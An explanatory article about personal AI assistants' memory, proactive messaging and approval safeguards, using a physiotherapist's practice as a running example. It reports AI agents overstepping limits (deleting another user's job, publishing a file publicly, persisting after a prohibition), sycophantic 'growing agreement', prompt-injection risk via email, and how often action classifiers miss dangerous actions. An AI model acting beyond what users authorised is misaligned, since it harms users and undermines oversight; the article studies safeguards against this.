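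These gains can't be credited to memory alone, because the comparison agent also lacked idle-time preparation. The test also favoured preparation, because the researchers wrote the scenarios so that some needs followed predictably from earlier ones. The simulated user also skipped any question that ProAct had already answered, whereas a busy person might not read an answer she hadn't asked for.

### Four ways memory goes wrong

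Facts an assistant has stored can go out of date. Suppose a type of fact, such as which person at a supplier handles orders, has a 3% chance of changing each month. The chance that an entry is still correct is 97% after one month and 0.97¹², or about 69%, after twelve. If the assistant holds 40 such entries and never updates them, about 12 will be wrong after a year, and the physiotherapist won't know which because nothing in the assistant's memory will mark them as wrong.

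The same calculation gives a sensible expiry date. The last column below shows how many whole months an entry can go unchecked and still have at least a 90% chance of being right.

| Chance of changing each month | Possible example | Still right after a year | Check after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | The practice's address | 94% | 21 months |
| 3% | A supplier's contact person | 69% | 3 months |
| 10% | Her colleague's working hours | 28% | 1 month |

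The rates are only guesses, and real changes tend to cluster, as when several suppliers raise prices in January. But the physiotherapist can still easily tell that an address changes less often than a rota. When an entry expires, the assistant should look the fact up again or ask her. It would do better not to store anything already in her calendar, and to check the calendar each time instead.

**Wrong inferences.** In the experiments with the desktop assistant Coco, models that had to infer a simulated user's profile timed their help less well than models that were given the true preferences. The scores don't show how many inferences were wrong. The physiotherapist has already written a paragraph about when she wants help, so her assistant should have to do less of this guessing.

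**An assistant can bring up a fact in the wrong place.** Joshi, a fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes someone who mentions a medical condition in one chat and later asks for help with a work email. If the assistant draws on the first chat, it may disclose a disability to an employer. She wrote in July 2025 that the assistants she examined offered no reliable way to prevent this. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) describes a milder problem, in which a chatbot seems overfamiliar because its user has mixed work and personal chats. Editing the fact wouldn't help in either case, because it is correct.

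**Growing agreement.** An assistant that remembers what its user likes may increasingly tell her what she wants to hear. If she rejects three suggestions to raise her prices, for example, it might note that she doesn't want to discuss prices and then say nothing when her costs exceed her fees. The evidence for this failure is weaker than for the others. Before bringing memory to more users, Anthropic tested whether it could lead to "over-accommodation" or reinforce harmful patterns. The company found that some responses needed refining and changed how memory worked. This shows that it took the risk seriously, but not how large the risk is.

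She can check for this herself in an incognito chat in Claude or a temporary chat in ChatGPT, neither of which adds to memory. She could describe her costs and fees there, leave out her own opinion, and compare the advice with what her usual assistant says. Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so she should repeat the test a few times before concluding that memory caused the difference.

### What to let it keep

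The user first chooses which subjects to leave out of the assistant's memory. By default, Claude doesn't store topics such as the user's health, religion or politics. A user can turn these on, for instance so that Claude suggests recipes that suit a gluten allergy. Claude then shows a notice whenever it saves something on these topics. Even then, Anthropic says it won't store government identification numbers, criminal history or immigration status. These limits mainly protect the user. The physiotherapist also has to protect her patients, so she tells the assistant to remember nothing about individual patients and to look at the booking calendar instead.

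Work and home should have separate memories if the product allows it. Claude can keep one for each project, so what it learns in one stays out of the others. Separate memories keep facts from turning up in the wrong place much more reliably than asking the assistant to be discreet, but they also make it miss some useful connections. An assistant that knows only about the practice won't notice that her father's hospital appointment clashes with a patient's. Marking the time as busy in the shared calendar would solve that without telling the work assistant about her father.

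Products have instead been moving toward shared memory. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) reports that on 25 August 2026 Anthropic gave Claude's chat and Cowork, its tool for longer tasks, a single shared memory. Anthropic's *Claude Duet* promises that a user's existing memory and apps are there from the first message. Someone who has confided in Claude for a year should read through its memory before giving Duet its first task, because they wrote those things to a chatbot that only answered questions.

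She also needs to see where an entry came from. Claude's topic files are easy to read and edit, and a correction applies to every later conversation. ChatGPT can show which past chats, files and memories it used for a reply, according to a post on longform.social. But Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that OpenAI acknowledges the summary page may not show everything ChatGPT remembers. Joshi had noticed a similar gap a year earlier, when ChatGPT's account of her personal life didn't match its list of saved memories. An item's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has forgotten it.

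### Deleting and moving memories

The assistant's notes are copies stored apart from the accounts they came from, so disconnecting an app doesn't delete them. *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that when a user disconnects an app, Duet and Claude both lose access to new information from it, but Duet keeps what is already in its memory. Duet continues to use conversation history and memory until the user deletes the history or resets the memory. Deleting the account removes everything.

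If the physiotherapist wants Duet to forget what it learned from her mailbox, she should first disconnect the mailbox, or Duet might learn the same things again. Then she should delete the relevant memory entries and any conversations that mention them. A full reset is more thorough, but it also erases her useful instructions, so she should save a copy of those first.

"Disconnect" can mean something else in a workplace product, even one from the same company. Claude Tag lets staff call on Claude in their workplace chat. According to Anthropic's *data lifecycle*, turning Claude Tag off deletes nothing on its own, but disconnecting the workspace deletes the workspace's data.

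The best guide to what dots may remember is the documentation for ChatGPT, which they are part of. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the possible sources of memory as past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can delete single memories or turn memory off. According to the longform.social post, telling ChatGPT not to mention something again only makes it come up less often. To remove it completely, a user has to delete it from every source, including archived chats and connected apps. Keverenge reports that a dot also carries context between ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams, so a remark in a work channel could resurface in a private chat. Users shouldn't assume that deleting a memory in ChatGPT's settings also removes it from everything their dot has stored.

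Meta is vaguer about Muse. Its announcement describes an agent that learns from conversations, reflects on what matters to people and gets "sharper along the way", while each person stays in control. Before sharing much, a Muse user should find out whether that control lets her read individual memory entries, delete one without deleting all of them, and see which app an entry came from.

She can test whether any of these products still uses a memory she has deleted. She tells the assistant something harmless and untrue, such as that she has switched to decaf, and checks in a new conversation that it remembers. Then she deletes the entry and the original chat, and a few days later asks it several times to suggest a drink. If it keeps suggesting decaf, a copy has probably survived. If it doesn't, the provider may still hold the information, because the test only detects a copy that the assistant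 uses.

When she moves to another provider, she has the opposite problem of keeping what is useful. Axios reported in 2025 that people could export their memories from ChatGPT or Gemini and import them into Claude. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories that developers can export as files. But Stanford HAI reports that providers still lack a common format, and calls for one that records each memory's source, how uncertain it is and how long it is valid. Without these details, the second assistant may treat the first one's guess that she ignores small invoices as a fact. She should read the exported file and remove such guesses before importing it. The old provider also keeps its copy until she deletes it.

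### When two entries disagree

Suppose the physiotherapist drops her $40 late-cancellation fee in June but tells only her colleague, by email. The assistant reads the email and notes that the fee has ended. It still has her instruction from January to mention the fee in replies to late cancellations.

The assistant could always follow the newest entry. That would give the right answer here, but it would also let anyone who can email the practice change her instructions, including someone who hides a malicious one in a message. If her own instructions always take priority, the assistant will keep asking patients for a fee she no longer charges. A better rule would be for the assistant to question an instruction when newer evidence conflicts with it, but not replace it. It would then ask her whether the fee still applies before drafting the next reply.

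To apply such a rule, the software needs more information about an entry than its text. Ding and colleagues propose six properties to examine. Three would settle most of this case: provenance (where the entry came from), authority (what entitles it to influence an action) and actionability (whether it is evidence, a preference or a command). The other three are scope (who may use the entry and for which tasks), mutability (whether and how it can change) and recoverability (whether anyone can undo its effects).

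Once she confirms that the fee has ended, the assistant has to revoke the old instruction everywhere. Deleting the original entry may not be enough. If the assistant had summarized the practice's policies in April, that summary would still include the fee, and the next search might find it. Ding and colleagues want deletion to include everything derived from an entry. They say that much of what current systems do changes what a search returns without erasing the information.

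Repairing the effects is harder still. If she sent nine replies mentioning the fee after she had dropped it, and all nine patients paid, she owes them $360. To find them quickly, she would need a record linking each draft to the instruction behind it. Ding and colleagues found that research has concentrated on storing and retrieving information. They describe rollback, which means returning to an earlier state and undoing what followed, as the rarest capability. They have proposed a test of how well assistants correct and recover from bad entries, and have tried it in a small pilot. For now, the physiotherapist can search her sent mail for "$40", which works because every reply stated the amount and she sent each one herself.

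## Choosing when it may act unasked

At 1 p.m. a patient emails the practice to cancel a 3 p.m. appointment. The assistant reads the email and sees in the booking calendar that another patient is waiting for an earlier slot. The physiotherapist would probably like to know, but she is treating someone until 2 p.m. She has to decide how far the assistant may go in a case like this without being asked.

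### From silence to acting unreported

| Step | What the assistant does about the 3 p.m. slot | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Nothing | An hour's income, if she doesn't see the email in time |
| Notify | Tells her that the slot is free | A moment of attention |
| Suggest | Proposes offering it to the waiting patient | Attention, and perhaps a look at the alternatives |
| Prepare a draft | Writes the offer for her to send | Some of the care she would take if she wrote it herself |
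| Act and report | Sends the offer and tells her | The chance to stop it |
| Act without reporting | Sends the offer | The knowledge that anything happened |

If the assistant does no more than draft, a mistake mostly wastes her time, because nothing leaves the practice until she sends it. But a suggestion that names one patient makes her less likely to think of another who never got onto the waiting list, and she can easily send a fluent draft without noticing that it gives the wrong time. Drafts can also need more access than people expect. AI Engineer's *Personal Agents* points out that saving a draft in Gmail already changes the mailbox. Her assistant has read-only access, so it has to show her its drafts in its own app.

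If the assistant sends the offer itself, she can only correct a mistake after it happens. She can phone the patient within minutes if the assistant reports what it did, but otherwise she will find out when the patient tells her or when two patients arrive for the same three o'clock appointment. Acting without reporting is best kept for tasks like filing newsletters, where an error does little harm.

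She doesn't have to pick one step for everything. Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026) describe a similar view in *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents*. Participants at the workshop, held in March 2026, wanted "calibrated initiative", in which a system decides each time whether to step in and how much to leave to the user. They rejected the idea that a better assistant is simply one that acts earlier or more often.

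### Horvitz's rule

Eric Horvitz proposed a way to decide when an assistant should act unasked in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He illustrated it with his scheduling program, LookOut. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated how likely they were to want to schedule something. It could then open the calendar with a proposed appointment filled in, ask first, or do nothing. The user could edit whatever it proposed.

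Let p be the probability that the user wants help, B the benefit of helping when she does, and C the cost of helping when she doesn't. Silence counts as zero. On average, helping is worth

pB − (1 − p)C

which is positive only when p is greater than C/(C + B).

If a timely message about a free slot saves the physiotherapist 20 minutes and an unwanted one wastes two, the assistant should send the message when the chance that she wants it is above 2/22, or 9%. If she is treating a patient and loses ten minutes to an unwanted message, the threshold rises to 10/30, or 33%. The same message can therefore be worth sending at 2 p.m. but not at 1:30, when she is with a patient. LookOut also waited longer before offering help with a long email, because people needed more time to read it.

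Asking first usually gives up a little of the benefit of acting and avoids most of the harm. Suppose asking is worth +8 if the user wants the action and −1 if she doesn't, acting without asking is worth +10 or −60, and doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that she wants the action, asking is worth 9p − 1 on average, which is better than doing nothing when p is above about 0.11. Acting without asking is worth 70p − 60 on average, which is better than asking only when p is above 59/61, or about 0.97.

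| Chance that she wants the action | Silence | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −0.6 | −56.5 | Silence |
| 50% | 0 | 3.5 | −25 | Ask |
| 90% | 0 | 7.1 | 3 | Ask |
| 98% | 0 | 7.8 | 8.6 | Act |

When an assistant has a 90% chance of being right, acting is better than doing nothing but much worse than asking. An assistant that couldn't ask would start acting at 86%, and would be wrong up to one time in seven.

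The 0.97 threshold depends heavily on how bad a mistake is, and also on whether she answers in time. If she could easily undo the action, so that a wrong one counted as −10 instead of −60, the threshold would fall to 0.82. If she often sees the question too late, so that asking is worth only +2 on average when she wants the action, it falls to 0.88. AI Engineer describes research from 2002 that weighs the harm of waiting for a person against the quality of the decision. It adds that the calculation may only choose among actions the user has already permitted, so an approaching deadline doesn't give the assistant permission to send anything.

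The rule's main weakness is that the assistant may misestimate p. If it puts the chance at 98% when the true figure is 90%, it will act and average 3 points, when asking would have averaged 7.1. The benefit and cost are also guesses, but she can make reasonable ones because she knows roughly what an empty hour costs her, and that a wrongly cancelled appointment is far worse than an unnecessary question.

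### Why most messages can be false alarms

Even an accurate assistant can send mostly useless messages, because most events in a person's accounts don't need attention. Say the physiotherapist's accounts produce 200 events a day, counting emails, calendar changes and bank alerts, and four of them deserve a message. The assistant detects 90% of those four and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, it sends 3.6 useful messages and 9.8 useless ones (5% of 196) a day, so 27% of its messages are useful.

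| Share of important events it detects | Share of other events it wrongly flags | Messages a day | Useful messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 13.4 | 27% |
| 100% | 5% | 13.8 | 29% |
| 90% | 1% | 5.6 | 65% |
| 60% | 1% | 4.4 | 55% |

Detecting every important event would barely raise the useful share, since there are only four a day. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would more than double it. In practice, a stricter assistant also misses more important events, such as 1.6 of the four each day in the last row.

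Under Horvitz's rule, an assistant may be acceptable even if only 27% of its messages are useful. With the figures above, the 3.6 useful messages save her 72 minutes a day. If each false alarm takes two minutes, she loses about 20 minutes and still saves about 52. If each takes ten minutes because it arrives during a treatment, she loses 98 and would be better off without the assistant. Sending messages at better times can therefore help her as much as making them more accurate.

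### How well current agents judge the moment

*PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) tested this judgement directly. Its system reads a stream of text about what the user is doing and, at each step, stays silent, helps at once using only the recent context, or searches its memory before deciding. It can still stay silent after a search if it finds nothing that justifies an interruption. The benchmark uses data that people consented to share and that human editors then revised over thousands of rounds.

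They found that language models were generally weak at the task. Many could either help well or stay silent well, but not both, as the false-alarm calculation suggested might happen. A model that helps readily also responds to a lot of noise, while a more cautious one misses important events. Training aimed at this problem improved performance substantially. The researchers' own model, built on a fairly small open model, matched leading versions of Google's Gemini 3 Flash when both had to answer quickly. It was more competitive in daily life than at work, where the large commercial models remained stronger.

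The invented assistant in the calculation, which detects 90% of the important events and has 27% of its messages prove useful, has an F1 score of 0.41. That is not unfairly low, since the three small models in the desktop assistant Coco scored between 0.32 and 0.48 after learning from feedback. The comparison is rough, because Coco watched a screen rather than an inbox and its scores could come from a different balance of misses and false alarms. The models behind this autumn's assistants are larger and newer and should do better, but it is hard to say how much better without a comparable test of the products themselves.

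A system can also decide separately whether to prepare something and whether to mention it. ProAct, the agent that works between conversations, sends the user a finished note only if the expected benefit justifies interrupting her. In tests by Hu and colleagues, ProAct reduced simulated users' effort by 11.7% compared with an agent that only answered requests. But interruptions don't break a simulated user's concentration, so the result is little evidence of how often a real person would want to receive these notes.

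### What interruptions do to people

For *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007), Shamsi Iqbal and Horvitz logged the computers of 27 people at work for two weeks. When an email or instant-message alert drew someone away from a task, they spent nearly ten minutes on average on the interruption and what followed from it, then another 10 to 15 minutes getting properly back to the task. Some of that time went on things worth doing, but ten minutes is still a realistic estimate of the time lost to a badly timed message.

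Delivering messages in batches seems to help. In *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being* (2019), Nicholas Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to different notification schedules for two weeks. Those who got their notifications in three batches a day reported feeling more attentive, more productive and in a better mood than those who got them as usual. People who got none reported few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something. The results are self-reported, but random assignment makes them better evidence than most. They support having an assistant send a scheduled brief rather than constant messages or none.

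An assistant that speaks first can also save effort, because the user doesn't have to work out what to ask. *Sensible Agent* (Du and Lee, 2025), a study at Google, compared two assistants for augmented-reality headsets. Ten people went through 12 everyday scenes, such as reading a menu or shopping for groceries. One assistant waited for a spoken request. The other offered suggestions unasked, and people could accept them with a nod or another gesture.

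| Measure | Waits for a spoken request | Offers help unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (0 to 100) | 65.0 | 21.1 |
| Preference (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Time per interaction | 16.4 seconds | 28.5 seconds |

People strongly preferred the assistant that spoke first, even though each exchange took 12 seconds longer. But that assistant also let them nod instead of talk, which may explain some of the drop in mental demand. The participants were also in staged scenes, with no work of their own to return to. The study shows that a well-placed suggestion can feel easier than a request, but it can't show how people would feel after a hundred suggestions.

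Participants also described the assistant as more like a collaborative partner than a tool, but people can feel that way and still trust an assistant more or less than it deserves. Trust can also suffer when false alarms are common, as research in medicine suggests. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions, in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006). Doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many of the overrides were probably justified, but a doctor who dismisses nearly every warning can easily dismiss one that matters. The physiotherapist could likewise start dismissing nearly all of her 13.4 messages a day, and she would then get no benefit from the 3.6 useful ones.

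People can also misjudge what they have allowed. AI Engineer describes a 2022 study by Malkin, Wagner and Egelman in which 23 pairs of people used a simulated voice assistant that spoke up unasked. Some misunderstood how far a permission went, or assumed that a lasting rule would expire by itself. During the session, only a minority opened the feature for reviewing their rules. If she allows more messages during a busy week, she should set a calendar reminder to reduce them again.

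### Dots and Duet in use

OpenAI limits what a dot can do on its own initiative. Reynar (2026) explains in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* that when the user isn't working with a dot, it looks for ways to help by reading connected apps with read-only tools. It can then prepare something to show the user. In OpenAI's example, an early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. This is encouraging for the physiotherapist, who wants help with this sort of paperwork.

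A reviewer had a similar experience when dots reached Britain in December. His dot had already spotted something he had completely missed, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today*. Stories like these show that the assistants can catch things people overlook, but not how many useless messages came with each catch. They also don't show what the dot missed, since a user who missed it too has no reason to report it. Assistants can also send odd messages, as Muse did to Meta's employees.

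Opinion was more mixed in February, when Fortune (2026) reported that early users of always-on agents such as OpenClaw found them fragile and unpredictable, and often had to watch them constantly. Shyamal Anadkat, a former engineer at OpenAI, said that most successful agents still needed frequent check-ins from a person or had tightly limited tasks. The models have improved a good deal since then. By December, *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) described the reception of dots as generally positive.

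Duet's main limit is how often it checks for new events. Anthropic says that Duet keeps track of connected apps throughout the day and messages the user only when something needs attention. Shao reported that it checks every few hours, so it can't react to an event until the next check. If Duet checks every three hours, an email waits an hour and a half on average. Suppose the physiotherapist needs to hear of a cancellation within an hour to have a good chance of filling the slot. A cancellation can come at any point between two checks, so Duet would see only about one in three in time, however good its judgement.

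More frequent checks would leave less of the subscriber's allowance for ordinary conversations with Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Duet’s Background Checks Draw on Subscribers’ Plan Limits* (2026). Checking every half hour instead of every three hours would raise the number of checks from eight a day to 48. OpenClaw's default interval is usually half an hour, or an hour with some kinds of Claude login, and users can change it, according to its documentation.

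If events start the assistant instead, a busy inbox can start it repeatedly. OpenClaw leaves at least 30 seconds between such starts and holds back any more after five within a minute. The physiotherapist may not need an AI to catch cancellations. An ordinary email filter could immediately send any message with "cancel" in the subject line to her phone, and she could use the slower checks to find unpaid invoices, which can wait until evening.

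### Who sets the threshold

Someone has to decide how heavily to weigh an unwanted message against a useful one. In Xie and colleagues' formula, this weight is a single number that multiplies the burden of an interruption. The user bears that burden, but the provider usually chooses the number or trains a model that behaves as if it used one.

The provider may gain from a message even when the user doesn't, because opening it brings her back to the app. If every message she opens is worth an extra e to the provider, useful or not, the provider's threshold for sending one is (C − e)/(C + B) instead of C/(C + B). With a benefit B of 20, a harm C of 10 and an e of 5, the threshold falls from 33% to 17%. The assistant would then also send messages with between a 17% and a 33% chance of being useful, which on average would leave her worse off.

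People raised this concern as soon as chatbots began to speak first. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) presented a feature that researched topics for the user and delivered updates, saying "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation." Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* called it "a new feed to scroll" and asked how often anyone wants a language model to contact them unprompted. The article was an opinion column, and its writer disclosed that his boyfriend worked at OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

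The best evidence that an assistant may message users for reasons other than their needs comes from Muse, which, if Ma's account is right, has built-in prompts to draw users back. Zuckerberg also reported what share of Muse's users open it on a given day. Companies normally publish such figures, but an assistant that dealt with everything in one morning message might score worse on time spent or sessions per day than one that kept interrupting. Kaur and colleagues argue more generally that engagement alone is a poor measure of success, since more time with an assistant may not do the user any good.

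Providers also have a motive to hold back, because background work costs them money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that dots first went only to Pro subscribers because they need so much computing power. A subscriber who pays a fixed price and gets too many messages costs the company more and is more likely to cancel. This argument is stronger for a paid assistant than for one that is mostly free. It is also getting weaker as efficiency improves, which OpenAI says allowed it to offer dots on the cheaper Plus plan. And it applies mainly to checking, because once the assistant has read the inbox, one more message costs almost nothing. A provider could therefore save money by having the assistant check too rarely and still send too many messages about what it finds.

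Providers also offer ways to use their products less. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* describes optional settings that remind people to take a break after a chosen amount of time with Claude, or add some friction during hours they have set aside for something else. Users can keep going in either case. The settings address how much a person uses Claude, not how often Duet contacts her, but a company interested only in engagement would have little reason to build them.

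None of this measures whether any assistant sends more messages than its users want. Testing that would mean asking users to rate every message for a few weeks and comparing the ratings with the provider's threshold. Still, the real incentive and the worrying Muse report are reason enough for users to set their own limits where they can.

### The physiotherapist's settings

Kaur and colleagues list several controls that would let users do this, including interruption budgets, adjustable levels of initiative and explanations of why a message came when it did. A budget is the most useful control for someone who can't estimate probabilities. If the assistant may interrupt only three times a day, it has to choose the three best candidates, and a provider that wants more messages can't get them by lowering the threshold. But a user may have five real problems in one day, so the budget needs a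 place for the other two.

Anything that doesn't justify an interruption can wait for the morning brief. Anthropic's product page for Duet shows what such a brief might look like for someone opening a café. Of the 41 items on the checklist, 33 are done or on track, Duet is monitoring seven, and one needs the owner's attention that day. The example is an advertisement, but it is right to leave the owner only a small share of the items to deal with.

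She writes her own version into the assistant's instructions. It may interrupt her up to three times a day, only about that day's appointments, and only in the gaps between patients shown in the calendar. Everything else goes into a brief at 7:30 a.m., with drafts of any replies. It stays silent after 6 p.m. Each message must give its reason in one line so that she can dismiss it quickly. If she dismisses one, the assistant shouldn't raise the matter again unless something changes, and it shouldn't assume that she has lost interest in all similar matters.

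## Choosing which actions need approval

The physiotherapist's assistant can read her email and write drafts, but she sends every message herself. She would like it to send the routine ones, so she would have to let it send email from the practice's address. That permission would cover a reply discussing a diagnosis as well as one confirming a time, so she has to decide which kinds of reply still need her approval.

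### Sorting actions

For any action, the user can ask whether she can undo it, how much harm a mistake could do, whether it affects anyone else, and how clear it is that she wants it. Based on the answers, she can let the assistant act freely, let it act if an automated check finds nothing wrong, have it ask her each time, or forbid the action.

| Action | Can she undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Who else it affects | Is her wish clear? | Treatment |
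|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an invoice to her to-do list | Yes | A minute | Nobody | Yes | Allowed |
| Confirm a time that a patient asked for | Mostly, by phone | An hour's income | One patient | Yes, if she has written a rule | Automated check |
| Pay a supplier | With difficulty | Hundreds of dollars | The supplier | Only for a particular invoice | Approval each time |
| Answer a question about symptoms | No | A patient's health or trust | One patient | No | Approval each time |
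| Delete patient records | No | Years of notes | Every patient | She would never ask for it | Forbidden |

The worst answer should usually decide. Forbidding an action costs her little if she rarely needs it, because she can still do it herself.

For actions that involve money, the user can roughly calculate when approval is worth the trouble. Suppose 1% of the actions the assistant proposes are wrong, and she catches 90% of those when she reads carefully. Reading one request takes 30 seconds, and her time is worth $80 an hour. Each request costs her 67 cents and prevents a mistake 0.9% of the time, so reviewing it is worthwhile only if the mistake would cost more than about $74. If an automated check has already caught 80% of the errors, that threshold rises to about $370. This calculation doesn't work for a breach of confidence, because money can't repair the harm.

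The last of the four questions is the easiest to get wrong, because an assistant can move in small, sensible steps from what a user asked for to something she didn't. In Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, Amanda Caswell is happy to let an AI find her a better internet deal, but sees a big difference between that and signing her up with a new provider. A user can make her wishes clearer by setting standing rules for which kinds of actions are allowed, forbidden or need approval.

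### Approval fatigue

When an assistant asks for approval too often, people stop reading the requests properly, a problem known as approval fatigue. Requiring approval for everything may therefore be less safe than it looks.

Most of the evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally asked for approval before doing either, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% by August.

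These rates don't prove that people were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were harmful. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them but only 3% of requests for single actions. That difference is better evidence of carelessness, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

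Fatigue explains only part of this, because the testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. After 50 or more requests, they caught about 5%. Commands can also be hard to read, and people paid to work on a made-up project have little to lose. The physiotherapist would probably do better at checking an email to one of her own patients, but the study can't show how much better.

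The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Frequent approval requests also drive people to turn them off. As of June, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests turned off. An assistant that asks about everything can therefore end up less supervised than one that asks only about important actions.

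### How an automated check decides

An action check is a system, separate from the model doing the task, that automatically tests whether an action fits what the user wants. Anthropic has described its own action check, called auto mode, in unusual detail.

In auto mode, Claude Code can read and search files without further checks. It can also edit files within the project, because programmers keep a history of those files and can reverse a change. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to a second model, a classifier. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning toward blocking. It reviews the action again, reasoning step by step, only if the first check flags it.

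Anything the user hasn't asked for counts as unauthorised, even if it would help with the task. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer system, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this, because the job might have belonged to somebody else. The physiotherapist would run the same risk if she asked her assistant to cancel Anna's appointment in a week when two Annas had appointments.

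When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude has to stop and ask the user.

Anthropic measured how often the check blocked harmless actions, using 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's work. It also measured how often the check missed actions it should have blocked, using 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

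| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the unnecessary blocks, but it also lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% is the most important figure here and the least certain, because it is based on 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%.

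In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user had asked Claude to tidy up a code change but had not said that it could overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

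Later tests suggest that such checks can improve. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, spent two weeks attacking auto mode with invented dangerous actions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of these actions, down from 12%, though it now missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

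None of this shows that auto mode is better than careful human review. Anthropic itself wrote that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Why the check runs outside the assistant

Having the assistant check its own actions would be simpler but unreliable, because whatever reasoning led it to a bad action will also make the action look justified. In one case at Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public website, which made sense only as a way to share a file.

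Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or anything Claude has read, so Claude can't talk it into approving an action and instructions hidden in a web page can't reach it directly. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier got worse at spotting overeager actions. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages as well as this material, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

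The drawback of this protection is that the classifier lacks context. Suppose the physiotherapist tells her assistant to pay the September cleaning invoice, and it proposes a payment to a particular account. Without access to the invoice, the classifier can't determine whether the account number came from the invoice or a fraudulent email, or whether the model made it up. She can compare the number with an earlier invoice, which is a good reason to require her approval for payments.

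A separate check can also stop an action when the model ignores an instruction not to take it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of both safeguards on the model behind dots. The model persisted in 15% to 17% of runs after a warning prohibited an action, but it never completed an action that a separate reviewer had blocked. The two tests measure different things, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a user shouldn't rely on an instruction alone to rule out an action.

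### Duet, dots and Muse

All three of the autumn's big launches combine approval with a separate check, but they leave different decisions to the user.

Duet asks for approval before actions such as sending a potentially sensitive message, making a payment or deleting information. Its approval card shows the action, the destination, any recipients and the content. Pogorelec reports that the card is outside the model, so nothing Duet reads can approve or reject the action. According to Anthropic, a separate check uses the same auto mode classifier as Claude Code. Another check looks for sensitive information in outgoing messages.

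Duet asks for the user's approval every time it makes a payment or opens a new account. It won't trade securities, move money between bank accounts or get into someone else's account even if the user approves, so these bans protect users even when they approve every request. The same rules apply to routines that run in the background, when the user is least likely to be watching.

OpenAI lets users decide more of this. According to OpenAI, they can define what a dot may do on its own, partly through Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before it acts. The system card describes this check as a second model that can block an action and instruct the dot not to try anything substantially similar. Dots also follow OpenAI's own policy on when to ask. OpenAI tightened this policy after testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. The changes also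 worked in tests where the user had told the dot never to ask permission, so users probably can't turn off every approval request with their own rules.

According to Meta (2026), anything Muse does must be approved before it reaches the internet by Sentinel, which runs on the same virtual computer but is separated from Muse at the system level. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel checks whether an existing policy authorises the action and, if none does, can block it or ask the user. Axios reports that users can also limit a permission to a single transaction or a period of time. This is close to a system of standing rules, but an action can match a rule and still be wrong. For example, permission to email patients would also cover an email with the wrong time in it.

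Meta also makes some purchases easier to reverse. Muse can pay with a one-time card number through Link, a Stripe payment service that offers free returns on eligible purchases. If Muse ordered physiotherapy tape by mistake, the user would then have to do little more than send it back, so she could reasonably allow small orders that she would otherwise want to approve.

### From code to email

The auto mode rates come from coding, and Anthropic stresses that its August data covers only Claude Code. They matter more widely now that Duet uses the same classifier. In October Anthropic also announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

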